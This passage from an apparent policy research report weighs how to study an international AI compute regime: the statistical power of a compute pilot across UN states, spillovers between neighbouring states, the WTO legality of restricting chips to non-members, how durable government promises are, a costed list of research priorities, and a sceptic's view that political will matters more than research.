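An offer that raised the share of states that join from 30% to 50% would be a considerable success, but the pilot would probably fail to detect it. The sample can hardly be made larger, because the UN has only 193 members. If the pilot did detect the effect, it would overestimate it, because only a measured gap of about 24 points or more would be statistically significant. The sponsor should therefore also measure the share of chips that auditors can find, which gives more information about each state than whether it joined.

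### States that watch one another

The calculation assumes that each state decides independently, but governments watch their neighbours. If Kenya accepts an offer, Tanzania may join without one, which would make the offer look less effective than it was. Tanzania may instead refuse to report anything until it gets the same terms, which would make the offer look more effective than it was.

To limit this, the sponsor could draw lots among regions instead of states. But states in a region tend to decide alike. With 12 regions of five states and a correlation of 0.25 between decisions in the same region, 60 states provide only as much information as 60/(1 + 4 × 0.25) = 30 independent ones. The chance of detecting the rise from 30% to 60% then falls from 69% to about 40%.

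Alternatively, the sponsor could make the offer to every state in random order, for example to 20 states every six months. This is fairer, and governments may accept a delay more readily than a refusal. Researchers could compare each state before and after its offer, and with states still waiting, so an event that affected all states equally, such as a fall in chip prices, would not distort the result.

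States would still influence one another if the offers were staggered. A government that expects an offer next year has a reason not to join now, and those in the last round decide when the regime already has more members. If membership has a tipping point, researchers could not tell how much of a late surge in membership was due to the compute and how much to the earlier joiners. They also could not measure the long-term effect, because every group would eventually receive an offer and none would be left for comparison. Whatever the pilot's design, researchers would learn almost nothing from it about the United States or China.

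### Would penalties on outsiders be legal?

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the World Trade Organization's main treaty on trade in goods, restricts export bans and requires members to treat one another equally. A regime that sold chips only to its own members would need an exception.

The most obvious exception is Article XXI, which lets a state protect its essential security interests in circumstances including war and other international emergencies. Kim (2025) argues that WTO panels confine the exception to wars and complete breaks in relations. On that reading, a supplier could not refuse chips to Kenya merely because Kenya had not joined a registry. China has challenged American chip controls at the WTO, but the United States maintains that panels cannot judge its security claims, as *The Battle for Semiconductor Supremacy* explains.

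Lawyers should compare other legal grounds for restricting trade before a negotiator settles on a text. Article XXI also covers goods that supply armed forces, which fits military chips better than a hospital's cluster. It also covers action required by the UN Security Council, where China and the United States have vetoes. Article XX allows measures to protect human life if they do not discriminate arbitrarily. That condition would favour copying the ozone treaty's clause allowing trade with non-members that comply with its rules. A ban on AI services from non-members would come under a separate WTO treaty.

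A supplier that lost such a case might face few consequences. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body for six years, most recently in September 2026, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. A state can therefore stop a panel's ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. The United States did this early in 2026 in a dispute with China over tax credits, as EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026) reports. But other suppliers may care more about trade law than the United States does, and doubts about legality would give them a respectable reason to stay out of the regime.

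### Promises that outlast a government

An American president can revoke an executive order with a signature. A treaty is somewhat safer, but George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking the Senate. Congress can approve money for several years, but a later Congress can cancel any unspent part. China's leaders face even weaker formal limits.

For each donor and supplier, lawyers could establish who can cancel each kind of promise, how quickly, and what compensation the receiver could claim. The answers would help decide how much of an offer a donor should provide in advance. Receivers also need protection against a leading state imposing new controls and then offering to relax them as a "benefit", a tactic Dennis and colleagues describe. A clause that set present access as the baseline for measuring benefits would make this harder.

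### What to do first with one year

A negotiator working to the UN secretary-general's one-year timetable could not wait for all of these studies. The costs below are rough guesses that assume $150,000 a year for each researcher or lawyer, plus equipment and compute where needed.

| Priority | Work | Cost | First useful results | What it would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legal opinions | $0.1 million | 3 months | Which threats and promises to put in the text |
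| 2 | Estimates for 20–30 states | $0.3 million | 4–6 months | What to offer each type of state |
| 3 | Choice experiments | $0.3 million | 6–9 months | Which terms officials reject |
| 4 | Verification trial | $5–20 million | 9–12 months | How much reporting or inspection to require |
| 5 | Database of 30 treaties | $0.5 million | 9–12 months | When to pay |
| 6 | Coalition model | $0.2 million | 9–12 months | Whom to invite first |
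| 7 | Compute pilot | $33 million or more | 2–3 years | Whether to expand the offer |

The verification trial should start immediately even though it ranks fourth, because installing equipment takes time. If there is money for only one study, the country estimates would be the best choice, because the coalition model depends on them and they would help set realistic terms for the choice experiments. The pilot cannot finish within the year. A treaty's members could instead make their first offers in random order and collect the results as the treaty grew.

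Researchers should also give each government the figures for its own country. The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that local relevance can matter to policymakers as much as a study's rigour.

### Is political will the real constraint?

A sceptic could object that the main obstacle to limiting AI is a lack of political will rather than a lack of research. If Washington and Beijing do not want a cap, surveying officials in Nairobi will not change their minds. If they become frightened enough to want one, they may sign without careful estimates of what each member gains. Research could also give governments an excuse to delay.

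The first part of this objection is largely right for a cap, since none of the six studies would make a great power want to stop. But political will can develop faster than technology. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to deep and fairly quick cooperation, and that investment now will determine how many tested methods are ready when governments want them.

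For lighter duties, such as keeping a chip registry, ignorance may be an obstacle. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort et al.) reports two experiments with Brazilian municipal officials that tested whether a lack of research information was holding back policy. Telling mayors about a cheap and effective policy, sending taxpayers reminder letters, made their municipalities about ten percentage points more likely to adopt it. A chip registry is a bigger decision than a letter, but evidence of what it costs might well influence an undecided government.

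Joint research can also continue when diplomacy stalls. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* finds that research cooperation on AI governance grew during a political freeze, when the two governments coordinated on neither rules nor enforcement. This cooperation has not produced an agreement, but it does mean that American and Chinese researchers could begin designing a verification trial before their governments agree on what to verify.
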